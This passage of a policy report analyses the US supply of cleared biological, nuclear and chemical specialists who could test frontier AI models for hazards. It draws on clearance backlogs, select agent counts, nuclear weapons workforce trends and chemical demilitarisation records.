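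GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024) found that the government also had no reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's clearances. MeriTalk reported that 22 of the 31 agencies GAO surveyed named incomplete or poor-quality data in IT systems as the biggest obstacle to accepting them. An agency cannot easily accept a clearance if it cannot find the record. ODNI is building a system to share vetting records among intelligence agencies, but in 2026 GAO was still urging it to fix the IT used for these decisions.

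Continuous vetting has added another source of delay. DCSA now monitors about 984,000 contractor employees this way. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complained that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract or a Special Access Program, and that they have no reliable way to find out when DCSA will resolve it. The person can often continue in their current job.

### AI in background checks

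DCSA began promoting its own use of AI in 2026. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted an official as saying that the agency was trying to use AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the results to a human. Contractors' investigations still average 97 days, so "months to hours" can only describe part of the process so far.

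Agencies have more experience with a simpler kind of automation called eVetting, which approves straightforward cases without a manual review. According to the Performance Accountability Council, 34 agencies used it for more than 102,000 favourable decisions in 2025 and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per case.

Both tools could shorten the queue for everyone by leaving staff more time for difficult cases, but the direct benefit goes mainly to people with simple histories. A senior scientist with foreign collaborators is less likely to have one. The effect also depends on which stage the tools speed up, because faster investigations alone would send cases to the adjudicators sooner, as happened in the winter of 2025–26.

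### Clearing an expert for a 30-day test

Suppose a 30-day window for testing a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409 opens on January 1, 2027, and a network security expert sponsored by a contractor applies for a clearance that day. At the current average of 243 days, the clearance would be granted on September 1, seven months after the window closes on January 31. If DCSA met its 75-day goal, the clearance would still be granted six weeks after the window closes.

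To have the expert ready on January 1, the contractor would have had to start by May 3, 2026, a month before Trump signed the order. A reserve of experts cleared in advance would avoid this wait. Permanent recruits face it too, and CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

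NSA recruits may wait a different length of time, because the agency has the authority to run its own investigations. Its processing times are hard to judge from outside. GAO notes that in 2023 the intelligence community's inspector general reviewed seven intelligence organisations and found that several did not record their processing times accurately.

New hires can often start work before their clearance arrives. The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 80% of people going through vetting do not have to wait for the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. They start after a preliminary determination, which requires a clean application, fingerprints and a few quick checks. For high-risk posts, this took 28 days on average in late 2025. At that pace, the security expert would start on January 29, with two days of the window left, and could do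 only unclassified work.

An interim clearance is more useful because it gives temporary access to classified information while the investigation continues. It is the only one of these shortcuts that could get an uncleared expert into a classified test within 30 days. ClearanceJobs points out that DCSA does not publish the share of contractor applicants who get an interim clearance or how long they wait, so the chance of getting one in time is unclear.

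Under the rules for contractors, an interim Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, and an interim Top Secret clearance covers it only up to the Secret level. An expert with an interim Top Secret clearance might be able to help with a classified cyber test without compartmented intelligence, but could not check a model's answers against the most sensitive nuclear weapons information.

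## How many people work with dangerous pathogens?

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people in the United States had approval to work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins on the government's control list. The figure comes from the 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments jointly run. It is the best public count of people with hands-on access to dangerous pathogens, but only a small fraction of them could take part in a classified hazard assessment. An illustrative calculation gives a range of one to 180 people.

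The 8,902 people worked at 230 registered entities, such as universities, companies and government laboratories. Of these entities, 119 could hold Tier 1 agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and include Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Only eight entities were approved for maximum-containment work, and five of those were federal.

| Employer | Entities | Access approvals | Share of approvals | Average per entity |
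|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 82 | 3,517 | 38% | 43 |
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 | 30% | 89 |
| Commercial | 39 | 1,221 | 13% | 31 |
| State and local government | 66 | 972 | 11% | 15 |
| Private non-profit | 12 | 752 | 8% | 63 |

There are 9,225 approvals, more than the number of people approved, because some people have access at more than one entity. Federal, state and local governments together account for about 40% of the approvals.

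The number of registered entities fell by 21% between 2015 and 2024, from 291 to 230. Approved transfers of select agents halved over the same period, from 463 to 231. Both declines suggest that fewer places do this work, but they don't measure how many people left it, since staff from a closed laboratory may have moved to a larger one.

As of July 2026, *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, the index of the programme's publications kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), still listed no headcount for 2025. The programme's newest publication, Federal Select Agent Program (2026), covers only how quickly inspectors issue their reports. The next headcount will be hard to compare with earlier ones. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) removed three species of *Brucella* bacteria, the agents that entities had most often registered with CDC, from the select agent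 list on January 16, 2025. A laboratory that works only with these species no longer needs approval, so the count could fall without anyone leaving the field.

### The FBI records check

An entity that wants to hold a select agent must give the government a list of everyone who will have access to it. The FBI then does a security risk assessment of each person, searching electronic records for anything that legally bars them from access. If the FBI finds nothing, the select agent programme can approve access, and the person needs a new assessment after three years.

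The law calls someone who fails the check a "restricted person". The FBI identified 18 in 2024, when the programme granted 4,210 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions for crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, and three were unlawful drug users. Four people appealed, and all four lost.

The check is much narrower than a clearance investigation, and foreign scientists can pass it, so approval does not show that someone would be allowed to see classified information.

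### Who the count includes and omits

The 8,902 people are not all scientists. Anyone with access needs approval, so the total can include technicians, animal caretakers and laboratory compliance officials. The programme does not publish a breakdown by job.

Many of the scientists work on diseases of animals or plants. The agents most often registered with the agriculture department are avian influenza virus and Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry. The list also includes a bacterium that wilts crops. Even the Tier 1 category includes foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, both livestock diseases. These specialists could help assess an attack on farming, but they are not the obvious people to assess a weapon aimed at humans.

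State and local entities are small, with an average of 15 approvals each. Most are probably public health laboratories that identify pathogens in samples from patients. Their staff can recognise a dangerous organism but may have little experience of growing or altering one.

The count also leaves out many relevant experts, including scientists who no longer need access because they have retired or moved into policy or industry, and those who never needed it because they study pathogens entirely on a computer. The select agent list also omits some dangerous pathogens. It includes certain laboratory-made combinations of the 2003 SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19, but not the ordinary COVID-19 virus. An AI model could help someone misuse an unlisted pathogen, and the person best able to notice might not have select agent approval.

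The count is a reasonable starting point for estimating how many people with current laboratory access could do a classified assessment, but it could be higher or lower than the total number of biological specialists in the country.

### An estimate of usable specialists

Multiplying the 8,902 approved people by each share in turn gives a rough estimate. Nobody has published these shares for this group, so the percentages are illustrative assumptions.

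| Assumption | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has expert knowledge of human pathogens | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Eligible for a clearance by nationality | 75% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Cleared at the level the work needs | 3% | 30% | 10 |
| Free to take the work | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Able to test AI models | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| **Usable specialists** | **1** | **180** | **180** |

In the low case, about 2,226 people have the skill, 1,669 of them are eligible, and 50 of those are cleared. Five of the 50 are available, and one of the five can test a model. In the high case, the corresponding figures are 4,451 with the skill, 4,006 eligible, 1,202 cleared, 361 available, and 180 able to test a model.

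The share of people with clearances affects the estimate most, because moving it from the low value to the high one multiplies the result by ten. Its range is based on the federal laboratories, which have 30% of the approvals. If everyone there held a suitable clearance and nobody elsewhere did, the share would be about 30%. If only a tenth of the federal staff did, it would be about 3%. The true share could fall outside this range, since some contractors and university scientists also hold clearances.

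Either extreme would require all five assumptions to err in the same direction. With 10% cleared and the other shares halfway between their low and high values, the estimate is about 19 people. Amazon used 67 graders for its uplift trials, although the trials covered four hazard domains.

If a test requires an eligible nationality but no clearance, the low case rises from 1 person to 33 and the high case from 180 to about 600. These figures may still be too low, because people without clearances are probably more likely to be available and familiar with AI. The clearance requirement greatly reduces the number of people who qualify even under generous assumptions, so a company or agency should be sure that a biological test needs secrecy before requiring clearances.

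The government could replace the most important guess with a count by matching two sets of records. The Federal Select Agent Program keeps a national database of approved people, and other agencies keep clearance records. The government could publish the number of people who appear in both without naming anyone. Some clearance records are of poor quality, so the count would be rough, but it would still be better than a tenfold range.

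### Is laboratory skill the right expertise?

A laboratory virologist can tell which steps of an experiment usually fail and whether a model's advice would fix them. This judgment matters most when the imagined attacker has only basic technical training, because laboratory work is then likely to be one of their main obstacles.

But a weapon also has to survive storage and reach its victims, and the attacker has to avoid getting caught. Virologists normally work with small quantities of virus and try to keep them contained, so their careers teach them little about these problems. A virologist might overrate a model that gives excellent laboratory advice to someone who would fail at a later step anyway. A virologist might also see that a model adds nothing to laboratory work and overlook its help with planning.

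Biodefence scientists study more aspects of a biological attack. Biological work at NSRI, a defence research institute at the University of Nebraska, includes aerosol science, forensics, intelligence analysis and modelling of threats and their effects (NSRI, 2026). The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, also employs biodefence scientists. A subsidiary of the research organisation Battelle won the first contract to run the centre in 2006 and later a renewal worth up to $481 million over ten years, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Awards Battelle $481 Million To Manage Biodefense Center*. The article also describes a federal Biological Threat Characterization Program, which studies the danger biological materials could pose to help officials decide what to prepare for.

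People in these jobs are more likely than university virologists to hold clearances and to have seen intelligence about real groups. Many would not appear in the select agent count, because analysts and modellers do not need to handle pathogens. They also have weaknesses as assessors. An analyst who has not worked in a laboratory for ten years may misjudge how hard a technique is today, and someone who has spent a career on state weapons programmes may be less good at imagining what a small group could do with an AI model.

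The rarest experts are those who took part in a biological weapons programme or inspected one. They have seen how teams with money, staff and government support got stuck, and few scientific papers describe this. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, so someone who joined it that year at 25 would be 82 now. The Soviet programme continued into the early 1990s, and United Nations inspectors investigated Iraq's programme during that decade. An inspector who was 30 in 1995 would be 61 now.

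These veterans' experience also predates much of modern genetic engineering, so they may be poor judges of whether a model's newest suggestions would work. While they are still available, they could probably help most by writing threat scenarios that others can reuse for many models.

The secret part of a biological assessment is mostly about the attacker, so a dozen experienced biodefence scientists would probably help more with it than a hundred newly cleared virologists.

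### Cuts and departures in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 headcount predates large cuts to the agencies that employ many of these people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lost roughly 20% of its workforce to layoffs and resignations after January 2025, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. That figure covers all staff, including cancer researchers and office workers, so the share of pathogen specialists who left may have been higher or lower.

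The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds most of NIH's biodefence research, is also changing its priorities. About a third of its $6.6 billion budget went to emerging diseases and biodefence, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. In early 2026, staff told *Nature* that the institute would probably give this work lower priority. NIH's leaders want it to concentrate on infections Americans currently face and on basic immunology. A change like this can shrink the supply of specialists for years, because universities train new pathogen researchers largely on federal grants.

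The clearest loss of laboratory capacity was at NIAID's Integrated Research Facility, also at Fort Detrick. It had 168 employees, including contractors, when managers ordered all experiments to stop in April 2025, according to a WIRED report quoted by Crooks and Liars (2025). *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) reported that an official had confirmed the pause to Fox News, whose source blamed repeated safety incidents. The pause may have been justified if safety was that poor. In March 2026, members of Congress wrote that it seemed to have closed the laboratory for months, and they were still asking about the laboratory's future, according to the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen. The 168 staff equal about 6% of all federal access approvals, though some may never have needed approval.

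The government also lost people who coordinated biodefence policy. As many as thirty White House staff worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, and at times since then nobody has worked on it full-time, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*. A workshop report from Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research (2026) describes a "stand down" of national biosecurity institutions. One scientist told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that every change of administration breaks some continuity, but the latest had been especially disruptive for biosecurity. These staff could have found the right people to grade a model's answers, though they would not have done the grading themselves.

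Prosecutions may discourage other scientists from staying in the field. In 2026, federal officials charged two virologists with breaking import rules after stopping them on their way back from a disease outbreak in Africa. One worked at NIH's high-security Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana. The dozen scientists interviewed for *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* (Houghton and Allen, 2026) thought any offences by the NIH researcher concerned paperwork and had not endangered the public. A scientist indicted for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison also becomes a restricted person, and so can lose access to select agents before any trial.

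The government has also halted some research that could make pathogens more dangerous, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. The halt may reduce the risk of accidents, but it could also leave fewer people with recent experience of such experiments. Those people would be among the best judges of whether an AI model could help design a new pathogen.

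The U.S. Department of War's (the newer name for the Defense Department) *Interagency Agreement* with NIH provides for the transfer of NIH funds to the defence office that handles nuclear, chemical and biological threats. That office would award contracts and grants for treatments, diagnostic tests and protective equipment. In *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (2026), House Appropriations Committee Democrats accuse defence officials of trying to divert billions of dollars from NIH. The transfer could bring more scientists into jobs with clearances, but it may do little for AI testing because the agreement pays for medical products rather than threat assessment.

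Departures do not always reduce the number of people available to test models. A virologist who leaves NIH may have more time and fewer conflict-of-interest rules to follow, and can take a job at an AI company. This helps with tests based on published science but may not help with classified work, because a departing scientist who held a clearance needs a new sponsor before seeing classified material again.

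## Who has worked on nuclear weapons?

About 60,000 people work at the laboratories and plants that design, build and maintain US nuclear weapons. Probably no more than a few dozen have both designed a weapon and taken part in an explosive test. Most AI tests do not require that experience, but many require people cleared to see nuclear secrets, because a model's correct answer can itself be classified. Clearances therefore matter more here than in any other hazard domain.

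### The weapons workforce

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, has fewer than 2,000 civil servants. They oversee contractors, who employ most of the people with hands-on weapons knowledge. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a July report on the laboratories' future needs, describes eight main sites. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design the weapons, four production sites make and assemble the parts, and a site in Nevada runs experiments.

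Four groups in this workforce could help with AI tests:

| Group | What they know | What they could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons designers | How the parts of a weapon work together | Whether a model's design advice is right and goes beyond published work |
| Materials and production specialists | How to make and shape plutonium, uranium and other components | Whether a model solves practical manufacturing problems |
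| Intelligence analysts | What foreign weapons programmes have tried | Which attackers are realistic |
| Emergency-response staff | How to assess and respond to a nuclear or radiological threat | Whether a small group's plan is credible |

The published headcounts do not divide the workforce this way, and they differ on its size. GAO reported about 59,000 contractor employees in July 2026, but its October 2026 review of staff cuts, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, gave about 70,000. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives 60,000. A year earlier, the Department of Energy (2025) reported 65,500 and mentioned a transfer that added 13,000 people, so some counts may leave that group out. All of these totals include guards, machinists and office staff, so they are very loose upper limits on the number of specialists.

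Many of these people are close to retirement. In an undated recruitment notice, NNSA said that more than a third of the workforce was within five years of being eligible. The share may have changed since, because the laboratories have hired heavily. Their directors said they had added thousands of staff in a few years, according to Ambrose, who covers science policy for the American Institute of Physics. But the Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) describes significant losses of retirement-age specialists in government and industry. Hiring can replace these specialists in number long before the new staff have the same experience.

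### Design experience after 1992

The last US explosive nuclear test, Divider, took place on September 23, 1992. It was the country's 1,054th, according to *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021). Until then, designers could check their predictions of how a weapon would perform by exploding it underground.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories lost most of their design work. Scheber (2025), in *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure*, traces this to 1989, when the government abruptly closed the plant that made plutonium cores. Until then, the United States had usually replaced old warheads with new designs. Afterwards, the laboratories extended the lives of existing warheads by replacing some of their parts, and each of these projects used only some of a designer's skills.

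By one estimate, only about 50 people in the United States around 2000 had both the knowledge to design a nuclear weapon and practical experience of tests. Half of those at Los Alamos were in their mid-fifties, so they would be about 80 now. Nobody has been able to join the group since the last US test, Divider, in 1992, and even someone who worked on that test at 25 would now be 59. If the estimate was right, the group has at most about 50 members today, and probably far fewer.

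The laboratories have tried to replace the experience of testing with supercomputer simulations and smaller experiments. In one kind, the subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with high explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) explains that data from these experiments keep computer models reasonably close to reality. The laboratories also preserve old records. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to capturing and sharing weapons knowledge, including the work of a division that looks after research records.

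Miller, in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, writes that the United States has kept confidence in its weapons without explosive tests. Scheber is more worried about the designers. No team has taken a new design from concept to production for decades, and Scheber thinks the laboratories rely too much on simulation. One experienced designer recommended about twelve hydrodynamic experiments a year, which shock a substitute for plutonium until it flows like a liquid. The main Los Alamos facility for these experiments ran four in 2023.

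That comparison covers only one facility, and Scheber is arguing for new warhead programmes. Still, both writers could be right, since keeping a well-understood weapon reliable is a different skill from judging an unfamiliar design. An AI tester needs the second skill because a model's suggestions may look nothing like a warhead in the US stockpile. A designer who has spent a career on life extensions has had little practice at spotting an original idea that would fail.

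Designers may soon get more practice. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2016, Congress created a programme to exercise the full range of design skills, but Scheber found no specific actions towards that goal in NNSA's annual reports. More recently, Congress authorised a programme for designing and prototyping weapons. The Energy Department also plans to begin development engineering on the W93, a new submarine-launched warhead, in fiscal 2027.

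### When the right answer is a secret

Information about nuclear weapons, and about producing plutonium and enriched uranium for them, is called Restricted Data and is classified no matter who creates it. In most other fields, the government generally cannot classify what private scientists discover on their own. The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for a machine's output, but how far the Act applies to private citizens is unsettled, because the government dropped its case against the *Progressive* magazine in 1979 before a final ruling.

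This complicates each step of a test, starting with writing the questions. A virologist can write a hard question from unpublished laboratory experience and give the answer to an AI company, but a weapons designer usually cannot, because the answer may be Restricted Data. Even the question might reveal which problems designers consider important. A public nuclear benchmark therefore has to rely on declassified facts, and a high score mainly shows that a model can reproduce publicly available information.

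Grading a model's answers is even harder, because the marks themselves can reveal secrets. Suppose a company sends its model's answers to a cleared designer. If the designer marks an answer correct, the company learns that it describes a real weapon, and even a wrong mark rules out a possibility. The designer cannot lawfully share either mark with staff who lack the right clearance if it would reveal Restricted Data. For the same reason, under Energy Department rules, cleared people must not confirm or deny the accuracy of nuclear secrets that appear in public.

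The amount a result gives away depends on how much detail it contains:

| Result for 50 answers | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A right-or-wrong mark for each answer | 2⁵⁰ | 50 bits |
| A total score | 51 | log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits |
| Above or below a threshold | 2 | 1 bit |

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Some bits are far more sensitive than others, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a government might release only a verdict. Repeated tests weaken the protection, because a company that changed a few answers and asked for a new score each time could work out many of the individual marks.

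A verdict without details gives engineers little help in fixing the model. They normally train it on examples of answers it should refuse to give, but here they may not know which answers those are. Blocking a whole subject would deny legitimate help to reactor engineers and physics students. Cleared specialists could instead help build a filter, as NNSA did with Anthropic.

Storing a model's answers can be a problem even if nobody grades them. A company that asks its own model difficult weapons questions might produce Restricted Data without having anyone who can recognise it. If a cleared reviewer found some later, the company would have to track down every copy in its logs and backups. It is unclear how the law would treat the model itself if it could reliably produce a secret.

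Running the test on a classified government computer avoids most of the storage problem, though the company would still have to hand over a copy of its model. The national laboratories are well placed to host such tests because, according to Horizon, they were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. NSPM-11 also gives the Energy Department a role in planning new high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security uses.

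### NNSA's losses since 2025

NNSA dismissed several hundred staff in February 2025 and almost immediately tried to reinstate them. Its acting head told more than 300 people that their dismissals had been reversed, though the agency had trouble reaching them, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration reinstates nuclear agency staff after mass firings*. During the government shutdown that autumn, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 employees and kept 375 at work, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA furloughs 80 Percent Of Workforce*.

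Most of the lasting losses were people who chose to leave. NNSA's federal workforce peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 and had fallen by 236, or 11.9%, by the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to GAO. Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog post on the full GAO review, adds that the agency hired 35 people in 2025 while 256 left. The number of staff in jobs NNSA considers mission-critical fell from 983 to 849.

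These civil servants mostly supervise the people who design and build weapons, so AI testing has lost fewer than 236 potential graders. The losses are more likely to affect testing indirectly, because NNSA sets the laboratories' priorities and may take longer to agree to lend a designer to a testing team when it is short of staff.

In April 2026, NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, planned to hire about 100 federal employees, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Williams* (2026). That would replace fewer than half of those the agency lost. NNSA has requested funding for 1,992 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2027, but the House Appropriations Committee's bill would leave the budget for salaries and expenses unchanged. An earlier NNSA study put the ideal number at 2,369.

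Meanwhile, weapons work is growing. NNSA plans to run seven warhead modernisation programmes at once in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). NNSA requested $27.4 billion for weapons activities, 35% more than its regular 2026 funding. Williams (2026) told Congress that NNSA would focus on producing weapons and would no longer be only a "scientific stewardship organization". Designers working to deadlines on these programmes will rarely be free to test AI models.

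NNSA has not worked out how many people it will need. It collected 20-year estimates of the scientific workforce from its sites but did not fully assess them, and had no plans to when GAO reviewed its work. GAO recommended a proper analysis, and NNSA has outlined steps towards one. NNSA requested nothing for its academic programmes in fiscal 2027, down from $100 million in 2026. Such a cut could reduce the supply of recruits, and House appropriators have asked NNSA to protect that supply.

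The new weapons work could help AI testing by giving more designers practice in questioning a model's output. The laboratories already use machine learning in their simulations, and a Senate committee has asked NNSA for a briefing on AI in weapons design. If designers learn this skill in their ordinary work, the scarcest resource would be their time.

### Does the shortage matter if material is the main barrier?

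A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide. A terrorist group without this material could not build a weapon even with a perfect design. The basic physics is also old, and in the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, young physicists produced a credible design without access to secrets. On this view, a model that improves a design adds little danger, and a shortage of people who can check its advice matters less than a similar shortage in biology, where an attacker could grow a large quantity of a pathogen from a small sample.

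This argument is strong for small groups trying to design a weapon, but weaker for a government that already has fissile material or the facilities to make it, because better advice could save that government time. A model might also help someone make or obtain the material. Information about producing it can be Restricted Data too, so judging that help may require a clearance. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, needs no fissile material. In Amazon's uplift trials, the radiological domain was the only one where the model's help met the company's test for concern.

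The material barrier also depends on people who guard and track the material, and NNSA has lost some of them. Officials told GAO that staff cuts had forced them to reduce some oversight of nuclear material security, and one field office lost about 40% of the staff who did this work, according to Bureaucracy Times. NNSA's 2027 budget request would cut its programme for securing material abroad by 26%, partly because the programme still has extra money from 2026. It would increase funding for nuclear counterterrorism and emergency response by 29%.

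The argument about material is more useful for deciding which specialists should test AI models than for deciding whether they are needed. Cleared production specialists and analysts of foreign programmes can judge whether a model helps someone get past the main barrier, which is making or acquiring fissile material. If there is time for only one classified test, it should probably prioritise fissile material over weapon design. That would also leave the few experienced designers free for cases where only they can tell whether an answer is right.

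## What happened to chemical weapons expertise?

The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons on July 7, 2023, and the people who did the work have been dispersing since. Most of them knew how to take weapons apart safely, which is only partly useful for judging an AI model's risks. The chemists who best understand the chemical agents work at a few government laboratories. The main US laboratory had a budget of more than $372 million in 2025, but it lost experienced staff that year.

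### The last two sites

The country once had more than 30,000 tons of chemical agents and started destroying them in 1990, according to Wheaton (2026), in *Chemical stockpile destruction milestone leaves lasting legacy*. The Army kept about a tenth of the original stockpile at two depots, in Kentucky and Colorado, and these were the last to finish. The Pentagon office in charge of both projects describes them in PEO ACWA's *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026) and PEO ACWA's *Pueblo Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026):

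| | Blue Grass, Kentucky | Pueblo, Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Mustard and two nerve agents, sarin and VX | Mustard |
| Weight of agent | 523 tons | 2,613 tons |
| Munitions | 101,764 | 780,078 |
| Last weapon destroyed | July 7, 2023 | June 22, 2023 |
| Staff at peak | Over 1,500 | Over 1,600 |
| Site closure expected | Fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2028 |

Many of the staff stayed on after the last weapon was gone because they had to decontaminate the buildings. In Kentucky they also had to destroy tens of thousands of drained rocket warheads that still held traces of nerve agent, which they finished only in September 2025. *Good Engineering and Good PR Couldn’t Save the Army’s Chemical Demilitarization Program* (Mauroni, 2026) puts the cost of closing the two sites at $1 billion or more a year from fiscal 2023 to 2025. Mauroni once worked for the Army official responsible for eliminating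 the stockpile.

The Kentucky plant still had 1,179 staff in March 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), and just over 900 that June, according to WEKU's *Blue Grass Army Depot expects to add jobs following chemical weapons destruction* (2025). Demolition of the main building began in April 2026.

The largest single loss of relevant skills was probably at Battelle, the contractor that ran the Kentucky plant's laboratory and monitored the air for leaked chemical agents. In February 2025, Battelle gave notice that it would eliminate all 245 of its jobs there, about a fifth of the plant's staff, within two weeks of April 24. Battelle has other defence research contracts, so it may have kept some of those workers.

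More than 250 contract workers at the Pueblo Chemical Depot in Colorado lost their jobs in September 2024. Colorado Public Radio's *The U.S. Army Pueblo Chemical Depot closes after more than 80 years* (2024) reported that all but seven had found other work or retired by late August. That was a good result for the workers, but the figure is little guide to what happened to their skills, because retiring and taking a job in a car factory both count as successes.

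Kentucky's retraining money also suggests that many people will leave the field. The US Department of Labor (2025) gave the region $2 million to help an estimated 1,500 people affected by the plant's closure, and 250 from a tyre company's local operation, find new work in the area. About half of the plant's staff came from the surrounding counties. Chemical defence jobs are mostly elsewhere, so those who want to stay will often have to change occupation.

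The Army has kept some of its own specialists. In December 2025, it ended the two Kentucky organisations' "surety" status, the special controls on chemical agents and the people with access to them. Wheaton writes that this freed surety experts for other Army work. The Army still has to assess and destroy old chemical munitions that turn up on bases and former military land. In 2025, it moved three detonation chambers from Colorado to Army organisations in Alabama and Maryland for reuse, so it still needs some people who can run them.

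### Which skills help with AI tests?

Chemical weapons expertise consists of several skills that rarely come together in one person:

| Skill | Who has it | What it can add to an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Running destruction plants | Engineers, operators and safety staff | How agents and munitions behave in storage and handling |
| Synthesis and agent chemistry | Chemists at a few authorised laboratories | Whether a model's advice would work, and what it has missed |
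| Detection and protection | Analytical chemists, equipment designers | Whether others would notice an attack, and how well defences would work |
| Medical treatment | Toxicologists, military and emergency doctors | Whether a plan's claimed effects on people are realistic |
| Inspection | International inspectors, arms control staff | What a hidden weapons programme looks like and where it gets stuck |

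Synthesis and agent chemistry matter most for judging whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Much of the work is ordinary organic chemistry, so a university or industrial chemist without a clearance can catch many of a model's mistakes. Far fewer chemists have handled the agents themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans these weapons but lets countries make small amounts of the agents for purposes such as research and protection, and only a handful of laboratories do so.

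The field lost few of these chemists when the two plants closed, because the plants destroyed chemical agents and never made any. The United States stopped producing chemical weapons in 1990, so someone who was 30 then would be 66 now. The number of people with production experience was therefore shrinking long before the last weapon was destroyed.

Plant staff still know things that are hard to find in a textbook. At Blue Grass, the mustard agent in many shells had partly solidified, so automated equipment could not process them and the contractors had to bring in a detonation chamber. An engineer who dealt with such problems may notice when a model's advice ignores the condition of real materials. This experience is most useful for assessing threats that involve old munitions or long storage, and less useful for assessing the threat from a small group that wants to make an agent and use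 it soon afterwards.

Inspectors could help earlier, when a company chooses which threats to test. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, had inspectors at both US plants. But an inspector who has investigated a government that hides its weapons would be a better choice than one who has only watched a government destroy weapons it has declared.

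Doctors and protection specialists can stop a test from overstating the danger, for example when a plan gets the chemistry right but exaggerates how many people it would hurt.

### The laboratories that remain

The US Army's Chemical Biological Center, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, is the Pentagon's main technical organisation for chemical and biological defence. It covers most of the skills in the table. Watson (2025), in *What CWMD and CBRN Defense Solutions Are You Pursuing?*, says it works on threat-agent science, protection, and agent destruction, and has 1.6 million square feet of laboratory and test-chamber space.

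Money does not seem to be the centre's main problem. *DEVCOM CBC 2025 Year in Review* (Rodeheaver, Borgeson and colleagues) puts its budget for fiscal 2025 at more than $372 million. About 82% of this, or $305 million, came from customers who paid for particular work. The Army agency that stored the stockpile supplied only 1% of that customer income, roughly $3 million, so the end of the stockpile should have little direct effect on the centre's finances. The total budget also covers biology, equipment engineering and other work, so it isn't a budget for chemists alone.

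The loss of experienced people is more worrying. The centre's director, Michael Bailey, wrote that there were "a notable number of retirements and deferred resignations" in 2025. (Under the deferred resignation programme, federal employees agreed to quit in return for months of paid leave.) Bailey thanked those who left for training their colleagues. He did not warn that the centre had lost any particular ability, but a director would be unlikely to do so in a promotional annual review.

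Another Army research centre, which works on aviation and missiles, lost 24% of its civil servants in 2025, shrinking from 3,338 to 2,550, according to the U.S. Army's *Year brought personnel challenges, technical milestones* (2026). The chemical centre may have lost a much smaller share, since most of its income comes from paying customers and the two centres do different work.

Replacing these people could be slow. A study of the Pentagon's research facilities found that clearance backlogs, difficult hiring and a lack of money for laboratories were holding back research (Peck, 2026, *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds*). A new chemist also needs years of practice with agents to replace one who retires. But the centre hosted 57 students and trainees in 2025, and Army chemical laboratory officers can learn from its scientists under an agreement described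 in the U.S. Army's *Army Organizations Sign Agreement Providing Hands-On Laboratory Experience to Soldiers*.

AI testers may find it easier to borrow chemists from Aberdeen than to borrow weapons designers, because the centre is used to selling its scientists' time. CAISSI could pay for a few weeks of a chemist's work, although its whole budget is less than 3% of the centre's. AI companies may also be able to buy the chemists' time, since Watson lists research and technical support agreements among the ways the centre works with industry. Testing and cooperative research agreements brought in $4.4 million in 2025. The chemists already have customers, so AI companies would have to compete for their time.

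Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has a smaller group of specialists at its Forensic Science Center, which identifies chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive materials from small samples. Livermore can also run classified tests, so it is a natural place for tests that need a chemist.

Britain's equivalent of Aberdeen is Porton Down, a government laboratory near Salisbury whose scientists identified the nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018. The two laboratories share methods. Rodeheaver and colleagues describe a project to bring Aberdeen a protective-suit testing system that builds on "Porton Man", Porton Down's instrumented mannequin.

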